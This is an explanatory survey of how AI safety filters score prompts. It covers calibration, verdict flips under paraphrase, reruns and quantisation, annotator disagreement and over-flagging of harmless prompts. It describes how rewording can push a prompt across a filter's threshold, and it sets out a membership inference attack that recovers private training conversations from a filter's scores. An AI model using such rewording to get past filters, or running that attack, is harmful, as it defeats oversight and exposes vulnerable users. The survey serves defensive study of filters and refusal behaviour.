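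For such a filter, the difference between a score of 0.4 and one of 0.6 means little. The corresponding logits are −0.41 and 0.41. If the filter's logits run from −10 to 10, the gap between these two is about 4% of the range. Changing a few words can move a prompt across that gap, and a prompt that scores 0.6 may be no more harmful than one that scores 0.4.

Scores that cluster near 0 and 1 are called saturated, and they make the threshold hard to adjust. Suppose a filter scores 10,000 harmless prompts. It gives 9,800 of them a score of almost 0, 150 a score that the computer rounds to exactly 1, and the other 50 scores in between. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 would stop the filter from flagging at most 50 of these prompts. Every threshold up to 1 flags at least 150 harmless prompts, or 1.5%, and a threshold above 1 flags nothing, so an operator can't set the filter to flag 1% of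 harmless prompts. Engineers can separate some of the tied prompts by keeping the logits instead of the rounded scores, but this doesn't help if harmless prompts have the highest logits.

Saturation is especially severe in guard models that write out their reasoning before the verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from one such model, which judges text and images, were at 0 or 1. When Na allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches. A guard that Na built to answer without reasoning had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%. Na's work focuses on response filters.

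In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues ran a more direct comparison at Apple. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a safety classifier and ran it with and without reasoning. Reasoning made it more accurate overall, but when they limited false positives to 1%, the classifier caught 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

Those averages combine prompts and responses. On the four prompt datasets, the reasoning version caught 87–95% of harmful prompts at the usual threshold of 0.5 and flagged 7–25% of harmless ones. When false positives were limited to 1%, it caught only 19–27% of harmful prompts. An operator who looked only at the 0.5 results would badly overestimate how many harmful prompts the filter could catch with fewer false positives.

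The team traced how this happens by stopping the reasoning after each token and reading the score. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. Once the reasoning reaches a conclusion, the matching label is almost certain to follow, so the final score no longer reflects the initial uncertainty. Combining the scores from the two modes kept the advantages of both. Neither study tested gpt-oss-safeguard, which also reasons before its verdict.

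### Rescaling the scores

Engineers can try to correct the scores without retraining the filter. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a temperature T, as ShieldGemma does:

score = sigmoid((u − s) / T)

They choose the T that best fits the scores to a set of labelled examples. If T is greater than 1, every score moves towards 0.5. Dividing the gap by a positive number can't change its sign, so every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same. The order of the prompts doesn't change either.

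At other thresholds, rescaling can change which prompts are flagged. If the operator keeps a threshold of 0.01 after applying a T of 3, the filter will flag any prompt whose original score was above about one in a million. If the new scores are well calibrated, the cost rule requires this change, and the filter was letting too many prompts through before. But an operator who sets the threshold by flag rate will flag the same prompts as before, because rescaling doesn't change their order.

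Hu found that temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of the six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which shows how overconfident the models were. A temperature of 9 turns a score of 0.999 into 0.68. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that needed this temperature, still flagged 85% of harmless items afterwards, because temperature scaling does not change the verdicts.

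Liu and colleagues got a much smaller improvement from the same method. They fitted the temperature, T, on one small dataset, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%. Hu had fitted T on half of a pool of items and tested it on the other half, so the fitting and test data were alike. When Liu's team fitted T on 100 examples from the same source as the test data, Llama Guard's error fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, whereas fitting on XSTest reduced it only to 26.0%. Fitting a temperature therefore helps most when the operator has labelled examples that resemble the real traffic.

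Temperature scaling treats both labels alike, so it can't correct a filter that leans towards one of them. Contextual calibration tries to do this by measuring the filter's response to a prompt with no content, such as a single space. It divides the probability of each label by the probability that label got for the blank prompt, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In terms of logits, this is a subtraction:

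new logit = logit of the prompt − logit of the blank prompt

WildGuard gives a blank prompt a score of 0.005, a logit of about −5.3. Contextual calibration adds 5.3 to the logit of every prompt, which raises the blank prompt's score to 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, WildGuard then flags any prompt that originally scored 0.005 or more. The correction is much smaller for Llama Guard, which gives the blank prompt a score of 0.245. One of the Aegis guards gives the blank prompt 0.706, so the same method makes that filter more lenient.

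The method reduced the average error on prompts for five of the six guards, though usually only slightly. For WildGuard, it raised the error from 14.4% to 24.1%, probably because it added 5.3 to every logit, which pushes prompts towards "harmful" whether they are harmful or not. This shift can make a guard look very well calibrated on a dataset that contains only harmful prompts. On two such datasets, WildGuard's error fell almost to zero, but on OpenAI's mixed dataset it rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. The shift may also explain the improvement on jailbreak prompts, from 34.9% to 26.2%.

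A blank prompt also gives a poor estimate of a filter's bias when the text is long. Contextual calibration, which relies on that estimate, made most of the filters worse at judging responses, and MD-Judge's average error rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. Temperature scaling did better on responses. The team also tried estimating the bias from the test prompts themselves, but this backfired on sets with only harmful prompts, where high scores are correct and not a sign of bias.

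Developers can also try to improve calibration during training. *UniGuard* (2026) trains a small guard model with a penalty for badly calibrated confidence. In one test, the filter decided a case only if its confidence was above a threshold chosen on development data, and sent the rest for review. The version without the penalty decided a much smaller share of cases when the input format changed. Training a filter to give paraphrases similar scores can also improve calibration.

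### When confidence comes from memory

A filter may also give an ambiguous text a very high or low score because that text was in its training data. This creates a privacy risk, since companies may train filters on real conversations about self-harm or mental illness. Someone who has a copy of a conversation could use the filter's scores to work out whether the company trained on it. Researchers call this a membership inference attack.

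Membership inference attacks usually consider all the candidate texts or focus on those the classifier is most confident about. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, proposed focusing on the most ambiguous texts instead. Any competent classifier will be confident about an obvious case, so its confidence doesn't show whether the text was in its training data. Memorization is a more likely explanation when a classifier is confident about a text that similar classifiers find difficult.

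To test this, the team trained two classifiers from the same language model on separate sets of examples, A and B. The classifier trained on A was the target, and the one trained on B served as a reference that had never seen the target's examples. A third classifier, trained on other data, picked out the ambiguous texts: those for which it gave the correct label the lowest probability. The team then compared the target with the reference on each of these texts:

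signal = ln(target's probability for the correct label) − ln(reference's probability for it)

Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 for an ambiguous conversation, and the reference gives it 0.45. The signal is 0.69, which suggests that the conversation was in A. For an obvious conversation with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the signal is only 0.01, even if that conversation was also in A.

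The team repeated the experiment with four language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and several kinds of data, including single prompts, long jailbreak conversations and conversations with people in distress. For a classifier that detects users who may need emotional support, the attack identified 19% of the distress conversations in the training data at a 5% false-positive rate. Hughes and colleagues report that this is 3.5 times the result of the usual method.

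If there were 400 such conversations in the training data and 400 similar ones outside it, the attacker would correctly pick out 76 of the first group and wrongly pick out 20 of the second. The attack is much less useful when most candidates were never in the training data. With 100 training conversations among 10,000 candidates, the attacker would find 19 of them along with 495 false matches.

The comparison with the usual method is less clear than the headline suggests. The paper's detailed results don't identify the baseline for the factor of 3.5, and they give the untargeted attack a success rate of 7–19% on the same kind of data, depending on the model and its training. The tests of ambiguous texts used only 20 examples per label, so a single wrongly flagged conversation can produce a 5% false-positive rate.

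The broader pattern is better supported. In all four models, the signal was strongest for the tenth of texts classified with the lowest confidence and close to chance for the tenth with the highest. It was also stronger for controversial topics than for financial crime, where the definition of harm is clearer. A separate test with Reddit posts about depression measured how often a text from the training data got a stronger signal than one from outside it. The usual attack reached 61–65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and concentrating on ambiguous posts raised this to 87%.

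The attack needs more access than most outsiders have. The attacker must see the filter's scores, but many applications show only whether they blocked a prompt. The attacker also needs a reference model trained on similar data, though a public guard model might work. The classifiers in the study were trained on only 800 to 5,000 examples each, and filters trained on far more data may memorise less. Hughes and colleagues did not attack any deployed system.

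Removing the vulnerable examples before training would be hard, because the team found nothing distinctive about their content. Training on several copies of each example strengthened the attack, while training on paraphrases weakened it and improved accuracy.

Adding random noise to the logits made the attack less successful without any retraining. Small amounts lowered its success by 2 to 5 percentage points on the same scale and reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. With more noise, the attack's success against the smallest model fell from 87% to 70%.

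That small average loss of accuracy comes mainly from prompts near the threshold. For example, the filter blocks the question about cleaning products from the first section by a margin of about 0.05 in the logit. At a noise level of 0.1, within the range that Hughes and colleagues call moderate, the filter would let the question through more than a third of the time. The operator could avoid this by adding noise only to the scores it publishes and basing its decisions on the original scores. An attacker who can submit the same text many times could still average out the noise, unless the filter adds the same noise to that text each time.

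## Why rewording or rerunning a prompt can change the verdict

A filter can allow a question and then block it when the user asks again. If the user changed the wording, the filter scored a different text. If the text was the same, the difference comes from how the filter ran, such as random sampling or rounding errors. Either way, the verdict flips only if the score crosses the threshold. Rewording can move a score much further than rerunning usually does, so it also flips some verdicts whose scores were far from the threshold.

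### How far a score has to move

The question "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" had a score of 0.31, or a logit of −0.80. Suppose the user asks instead, "Which household chemicals are dangerous together?", and the new wording adds 0.9 to the logit. The score rises to 0.52, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 now blocks the question. The same shift would raise a score of 0.0025 to only 0.006.

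A small shift in a prompt's logit can change the verdict only if that logit is close to the threshold's logit. A threshold of 0.5 has a logit of 0, so the cleaning question was 0.8 away from it and the other prompt was 6.0 away. With a threshold of 0.01, small shifts change the verdict for different prompts. The filter would block the cleaning question in either wording, but adding 0.9 to the logit of a prompt that scored 0.0045 would raise its score to 0.011, which is over the threshold.

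Suppose that rewording shifts the logit up or down at random, following a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the prompt's logit is a distance d from the threshold's, then

chance of a flip = Φ(−d / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With a σ of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, a rewording flips the cleaning question 19% of the time and the prompt that scored 0.0025 practically never.

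### Flip rates for six guard models

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how often paraphrases flip the verdicts of six open guard models. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about groups of people. They used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to answer the prompts, paraphrase its answers, and discard any paraphrase it rated as different in meaning.

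The study therefore tests responses rather than prompts. A score near 1 means that the guard rates a response as harmless. The table shows the share of original responses for which at least one paraphrase got the opposite label at a threshold of 0.5.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0–0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25–0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
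| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

A filter can change its verdict even when it was confident. The larger Granite Guardian, a model from IBM, flipped on 60% of the responses it had confidently labelled unsafe and on only 24% of the ambiguous ones. It almost never flipped on responses it had confidently labelled safe.

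The rates are high partly because the study counts a prompt as flipped if any one of its paraphrases changes the label, so the rate grows with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase has a 10% chance of flipping the label and the paraphrases are independent, at least one of ten will do so 65% of the time. A rate of 60% could therefore mean that each of ten paraphrases flips the label less than 9% of the time.

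"Confidently unsafe" is also too strong a label for some responses, because it covers every score below 0.25. A score of 0.25 is only 1.1 logits from the threshold. With a σ of 0.9, a single paraphrase would flip such a response 11% of the time, and at least one of ten paraphrases would flip it 69% of the time. The confidently safe bin is just as wide, but most of its responses may score very close to 1, where a flip takes a much larger shift. Some of the bins may also be small. The smaller Granite Guardian's rate for confidently unsafe responses, 35.71%, would match 5 out of 14. If those were the counts, the true rate could be between about 13% and 65%.

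It is harder to tell whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. When Pinneri and Louizos tested the Qwen judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. That share rose above 90% only at a strict setting that rejected more than nine in ten of the true matches. The share was probably higher for the study's own paraphrases, because most deliberate paraphrases should keep the meaning, while only a quarter of the test pairs matched. If 80% of the paraphrases kept the meaning and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 96% of those it accepted would be sound. But its error rates might well be higher, since a faulty paraphrase is harder to spot than an unrelated sentence.

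Paraphrasing can change a sentence's meaning, as one of the paper's examples shows. The original says that some people must return to "their respective national jurisdictions", and the paraphrase says that they "should go back to their own country". Llama Guard's safety score fell from 0.50 for the original to 0.02 for the paraphrase. The paraphrase is a familiar taunt, so a careful person might also judge the two differently. Some of the recorded flips may therefore be correct responses to a change in meaning.

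A refusal is harmless however it is phrased, so a guard should score every refusal as safe. The larger Llama Guard 3 model scored a set of hand-written refusals as replies to many prompts. "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" had an average safety score of 0.98, but after at least one prompt it scored 0.99 lower than a standard refusal. That put its score close to 0, meaning almost certainly unsafe. In such cases the guard was probably judging the prompt instead of the reply, a fault that Lenin and colleagues also found in their response filter. Refusals that offered help with something else got nearly the same score after every prompt.

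### Training a filter to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to give paraphrases similar scores. For each set of paraphrases, they computed a target score and adjusted a small number of added weights to reduce the average distance from it:

loss = average of |score of each paraphrase − target|

The obvious target is the average score, but a few misleadingly high scores can pull it up. The team therefore designed a target that depends on the skew of the scores, meaning which side has the longer tail. They convert the scores to logits, find the median and the quartiles Q1 and Q3 (the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list) and compute

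skew = (Q3 + Q1 − 2 × median) / (Q3 − Q1)

The target is the 25th percentile of the paraphrases' scores if a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, and the 75th if a few look much less safe. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, which leans slightly towards caution.

Suppose five paraphrases have safety scores of 0.18, 0.27, 0.38, 0.82 and 0.95. Their average is 0.52, so training towards it would teach the guard to label all five safe. But two scores are far above the others, which gives a skew of about 0.6. The target therefore becomes 0.27, and the guard learns to label all five unsafe.

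This training uses no human labels, so it can't identify which of the conflicting scores was right. If the guard misses a harmful response in four wordings out of five, the training will teach it to ignore the one correct score.

Training towards the average did reduce flips the most in the ambiguous range, but largely by pushing scores towards "safe", and it made the guards less accurate. The skew-based target worked better. The paper's main result is that it cut the flip rate by about 58%, averaged over the three bins and the six guards. That figure is hard to interpret, because rescaling the scores with a temperature reduced the same average from 36% to 21% without changing a single verdict. It had only moved responses from one bin to another. (The paper's own averages are also unreliable in places: the larger Granite Guardian's three bins average 5.3% after training, but the paper gives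 9.1%.)

Counting flips separately on each side of the threshold avoids the problem with the bins. The table shows these flip rates before and after training, along with accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human labels.

| Guard model | Flips among responses labelled unsafe | Flips among responses labelled safe | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
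| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 25.6% → 18.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 28.3% → 18.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 8.7% → 12.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 4.7% → 8.9% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 48.3% → 44.4% |
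| ShieldGemma (2B) | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 48.3% → 42.3% |

All six guards became steadier on responses they labelled unsafe, but five of the six became less steady on responses they labelled safe. If most traffic is safe, the total number of flips could have risen. Accuracy improved for five guards, which rescaling could not have achieved at this threshold. Calibration improved by up to 35% for Llama Guard but got worse for both Granite Guardians, which had been the best calibrated.

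The team then tried styles that the training had not included, such as legalese, mock Shakespeare and pirate talk. Before training, these styles flipped the verdict on between 6% and 49% of confidently safe responses, compared with less than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. Training lowered the flip rate in 14 of the 18 combinations of guard and bin. However, it raised the rate for confidently safe responses in three guards, including the larger Granite Guardian (from 19% to 27%). The guards may have partly learned to ignore the habits of one paraphrasing model.

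### Sending the same text twice

A guard model can write its verdict by sampling, which means choosing each word at random in proportion to its probability. A prompt with a score of 0.31 would then get the label "unsafe" in about 31% of runs. Sampling in effect removes the threshold, so the filter would block even a prompt with a score of 0.01 about once in a hundred runs. The operator can prevent this by comparing the score with a threshold or by always choosing the most likely word, which is called greedy decoding. Verdicts can vary more when a guard model reasons first, because a different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

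*DynaGuard* (2025), a paper on guard models that enforce user-written policies, repeated its tests two to six times with different random seeds. Across six public safety datasets, the standard deviation of F1 ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 points for WildGuard and from 5.3 to 11.2 for ShieldGemma. These figures don't show how many verdicts changed, because two runs can disagree about many texts and still have the same F1.

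Greedy decoding removes most of this variation. Hu ran general-purpose models as filters with three seeds each, and the standard deviation of their error rates was never above 1.2 percentage points and was usually zero. But identical text can still get different verdicts. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much guardrails contribute to refusals, found that the language model it used to judge responses changed its verdict on 3% to 7% of byte-identical responses.

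### Rounding errors and compressed copies

Even without sampling, a filter's score can depend on how busy the server is, because server load can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and it rounds after each addition. Many models use a 16-bit number format called bf16, which keeps only about two to three significant digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 has no effect either. If the computer adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Hardware usually keeps more digits during a long sum, which makes the errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

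A server processes several prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) tested this in *Same Text, Different Prediction* on 180 small classifiers for tasks such as sentiment and news topics, none of them safety filters. In a 32-bit format, changing the batch size flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons. In the 16-bit format bf16, the largest change in a text's probability was 56.7 percentage points. Pinneri and Louizos ran ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian in bf16, so the format is relevant to real guard models, although changes this large may be rare.

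Other users' prompts can also change the verdict when they are processed in the same batch. Some systems save memory by converting activations to 8-bit integers, using a scale computed from the whole batch. An unusually large value in one prompt changes the scale for all the others. With batches of 256, this flipped up to about 3.7% of labels in the most sensitive type of classifier. Kasa and colleagues removed the effect by fixing the scale in advance.

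Operators can also change verdicts by replacing a filter with a quantised copy, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) separates this effect from ordinary rerun noise in two Cloudflare models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Like many guard models, they turn a text into probabilities for a few options, though they aren't safety filters. The table gives the share of 2,400 decisions that changed.

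| Change | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the server (llama.cpp software) | 0% | 0% |
| Restarting the server (vLLM software, 16-bit model) | 0% | 0.17% |
| Restarting the server (vLLM software, 4-bit copy) | 0.83% | 0.92% |
| Processing 8 texts at a time instead of 1 | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Using an 8-bit copy | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| Using a 4-bit copy | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

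Decisions flipped mainly when the original model was unsure. Some of these tasks had dozens of similar options to choose from. A filter's verdicts on ordinary traffic would probably flip less often, since most prompts score far from its threshold.

Compression can change many answers while leaving average accuracy almost the same. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit copy of the 27B model got only six fewer right than the original, although 436 answers went from correct to wrong and 430 from wrong to correct. An operator who checked only a compressed filter's accuracy could miss hundreds of changed verdicts.

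The formula for random shifts works well for some kinds of compression. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applied it to quantised reward models, which score how good a response is. In all 30 combinations of model and compression method, the formula slightly overestimated the number of flips, and at least 89% of the flips occurred within two standard deviations of a tie. It failed for one general-purpose model that the study used as a judge, predicting that 23.6% of decisions would flip when 37.6% did. Some of the decisions that flipped had seemed unlikely to, because they were three to five standard deviations from a tie.

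Operators can make reruns more repeatable, but this takes more computation. Kasa and colleagues used arithmetic routines that always add numbers in the same order, which removed the effect of batch size but took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long on large batches. Another method recomputes only the decisions near the boundary, using one fixed setup. In a test, it caught all 44 verdict flips while recomputing 22% of the texts.

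### Rewriting the filter's instructions

Editing a guard model's instructions can change every score, even when users send the same text as before. Hu asked four models to answer (A) to flag a text and (B) to allow it, then swapped the letters. In two of the models, the swap sometimes changed an overall tendency to flag too much into one to flag too little, or the reverse. Rewording the instructions did this in only one of 12 tests.

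Filters such as gpt-oss-safeguard read a whole written policy, which gives operators more text to change. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote safety policies without changing their meaning, and three people checked each rewrite. Four language models then judged records of what AI agents had done, under both the old and the new wording. The team also ran the original wording three times to measure ordinary rerun noise and subtracted it:

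excess flip rate = flips after the rewrite − flips on rerunning the original

The excess reached 9.1 percentage points. For three of the four judges, the most disruptive change was moving exceptions from the middle of a rule to a separate section at the start.

The policy did affect the judges' verdicts. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32–71% of verdicts changed, nearly all in the expected direction. But with rewrites that kept the meaning, 18–43% of the flips were on clear cases, where the human labels were the same under strict and lenient standards. The team chose a main sample in which half the cases were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the full dataset, so clear cases could make up a larger share of flips in ordinary use. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, had no excess flips, though 31% of its flips were on clear cases.

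### Variable refusals by the model itself

The language model behind the filter can also refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A refusal is part of the generated text, so there is usually no single score to compare with a threshold. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) define a model's boundary as the prompts on which it behaves acceptably about half the time. They estimate that rate by running each prompt 40 times, which still leaves a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for estimates near 50%, whereas a classifier gives its score in a single run.

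These refusals appear to vary more than the verdicts of a filter that always takes the most likely label. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The label changed at least once for 18–28% of prompts, depending on the model. It changed for 13–24% at a temperature of 1.0 and still changed for 5–12% with greedy decoding. As in the paraphrase tests, a single different result counts as a flip. Some flips also came from the labelling. When a different judge labelled the same replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 27% to 32%.

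Rewording a prompt can also change the verdict. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) introduces a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts in groups of close paraphrases and reports that some models accepted one wording and refused another. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tests three wordings of each of 300 requests. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 gave all three wordings the same verdict for 87–89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 did so for 75%.

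Gondil collected one reply to each of three wordings, so a request's refusal rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Gondil's finding that almost no requests had a rate between 40% and 60% is therefore a result of the design, and is weak evidence for the conclusion that models are rarely undecided.

When researchers test a response filter by rerunning the whole system, they can mistake variation in the model's responses for variation in the filter. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) repeated 700 identical prompts with greedy decoding, and 6.3% of the responses differed, typically after about 450 identical characters. A filter that then changes its verdict may be reacting correctly to a new response. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a judge was stable when it scored the same saved text again, but at most one in 100 responses was identical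 when the models ran a second time. To measure the filter alone, a tester has to save the response and score that exact text repeatedly.

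## Borderline requests on which people and policies disagree

A filter could give every wording of a prompt the same verdict and still be wrong, and for some prompts people don't agree on what the right verdict is. Engineers train and test filters on labels from people or language models. When the labellers disagree, the filter learns from contradictory examples, and nobody can measure its accuracy precisely.

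### Why some requests have no agreed answer

A vague policy is one cause of disagreement. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give the example of a ban on "offensive language", which leaves open whether a teacher may quote such language in a lesson. Some labellers also misunderstand their task, and others understand both the task and the policy but have different values. Depending on the cause, a company should rewrite its policy, train its labellers or decide whose values to follow. The usual practice of taking a majority vote hides the cause of the disagreement.

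The team looked for these causes in 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some misunderstood the task and marked harmless replies as unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, a case the policy didn't clearly cover. Age groups also differed. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot eventually steered the talk towards Mount Everest. Millennial raters saw this as unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

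With prompts, labellers also have to guess why the user is asking. Sometimes the text makes the purpose clear, as in these invented pairs.

| Harmless request | Same topic, different intent |
|---|---|
| "What signs tell investigators that a fire was deliberate?" | "How do I start a fire without leaving signs for investigators?" |
| "How can I tell if someone is reading my messages?" | "How can I read someone's messages so that they can't tell?" |
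| "Which windows do burglars try first? I want to fit better locks." | "Which windows should I try first? The house has good locks." |

Most people could label all six from the text alone. But if the homeowner leaves out the second sentence, "Which windows do burglars try first?" could come from a homeowner or a burglar. A filter that reads only the text can't tell which, and can at best estimate how many of the people who send those words mean harm.

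### How often labellers disagree

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked people to label the prompts that a classifier found hardest. The team trained three small classifiers on part of WildGuardMix, a public set of labelled prompts, and averaged their scores for the rest. It kept English prompts with an average score between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of them were adversarial, according to the original dataset. Six students then rated the prompts on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", usually spending about a minute on each. When the team merged the four ratings into two labels, the agreement between annotators was 0.55 on a measure called Cohen's kappa:

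κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half the labels were "harmful", chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two annotators agreed on 77.5% of prompts and gave opposite labels to the other 22.5%.

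The paper describes most disagreements as small because they fell between neighbouring points on the scale. But the line between allowing and blocking runs between two of those points, "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful", so even a small disagreement can change whether a prompt is blocked. Annotators could also flag a prompt for removal if it was nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous. The team dropped 11% of annotations, mostly because of these flags, so agreement on the full set may have been lower.

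The students changed the labels of 27.5% of prompts, 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The new labels seem better, since a filter trained on them reached an average F1 of 0.811 on other tests, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the old labels. *Protect* (2025) reports a similar rate of disagreement, about 20%, between a model-assisted review of publicly available safety datasets and their original labels.

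Ferrao's study doesn't prove that people disagree more near a filter's threshold, because none of the prompts the students labelled had extreme scores. Agreement does seem higher on more ordinary material. Annotators for *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, saw each item with the rule it might break. Their individual answers matched the dataset's label for 88.1% of basic queries and 82.8% of refined ones, but only 72.6% of model responses.

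Other teams found higher agreement on responses. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a test of Arabic language models, annotators agreed on 85.8% of 1,440 responses, with a kappa of 0.71. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators reached an average kappa of 0.79 across nine sets of responses, but only 0.48 on the set with the lowest agreement. Kappa can mislead when nearly every item has the same label, because chance agreement is then very high. In one of the nine sets, for example, the annotators were unanimous on 92% of items, yet kappa was only 0.53.

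Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the disagreement. When Oesterling's team had five models label responses about drugs and weapons, pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of them. The disagreement also predates chatbots. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites an earlier study of tweets in which raters' agreement on toxicity had a kappa of only 0.25.

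Some conflicts arise because policies differ. One of Ferrao's annotators rated a request for an insult about someone's hairy back as "completely harmful". Astroware AI, which developed the open prompt filter *HaloGuard 1.0*, ruled that a request for a joke about men was safe. Under its policy, a prompt's score depends on whether the user wants help doing harm, so a message that only swears at the chatbot should score near zero. A filter for toxic language would flag that message, and both filters would be correct by their own rules.

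### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Disagreement limits how accurate a filter can appear to be. Suppose testers compare its verdict with the label of one randomly chosen annotator. If q is the share of people who would call a prompt harmful, the best possible filter gives the more popular label and is right with probability

max(q, 1 − q)

If a share q of people would give a prompt one label and the rest would give it the other, two annotators agree on that prompt with probability q² + (1 − q)². If people split 87 to 13 on every prompt, two annotators agree 77.5% of the time, and no filter can score above 87%. Agreement would also be 77.5% if people were unanimous on 55% of prompts and evenly split on the other 45%, but then no filter could score above 77.5%. These two cases are the extremes, so if Ferrao's annotators did agree on 77.5% of prompts, the highest possible score on that set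 is between 77.5% and 87%.

A filter that scores 95% against single annotators on borderline prompts where people disagree should arouse suspicion, because it may have learned those annotators' habits.

Hiring more annotators makes the majority label more reliable only when people lean toward one answer. If people split 87 to 13 on a request, a majority vote of three annotators gives the popular label about 95% of the time. If they split evenly, the majority vote of 101 annotators is equally likely to go either way, and hiring a different 101 could change the "correct" label.

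Disagreement about borderline requests barely limits the accuracy a filter can reach on an ordinary test set. If one prompt in twenty is this contentious and everyone agrees about the rest, the highest possible accuracy is about 99%. A developer can therefore report excellent overall accuracy without learning much about the prompts on which users and policies disagree.

### Verdicts that follow the vocabulary

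A filter can also misjudge prompts that people agree on, simply because the prompts contain alarming words. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, tests for this with 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, along with unsafe prompts for contrast. One harmless example, quoted in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), is a question about how to kill a Python process. *TERM* (2026) also uses OKTest, a similar set with 300 harmless test prompts.

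Ferrao and colleagues ran XSTest on a range of guard models and general-purpose models, with these results.

| Model used as a filter | F1 on XSTest |
|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 94.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 83.6% |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 82.3% |

The team's own best filter, which was trained to describe what the user wanted before giving its verdict, reached 95.8%. Its training rewarded descriptions that matched human-written ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a guard with an F1 of 95.6% that wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts, which would be 12 out of 250.

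An F1 score doesn't show which kind of mistake a filter makes, so Llama Guard 4 may have flagged too many harmless prompts or missed too many harmful ones. The refusal rate on harmless prompts isn't enough on its own either, because a model that answered everything would have a perfect record. The model in *IndicGuard* (2026) refused none of XSTest's harmless prompts but complied with 41% of the unsafe ones.

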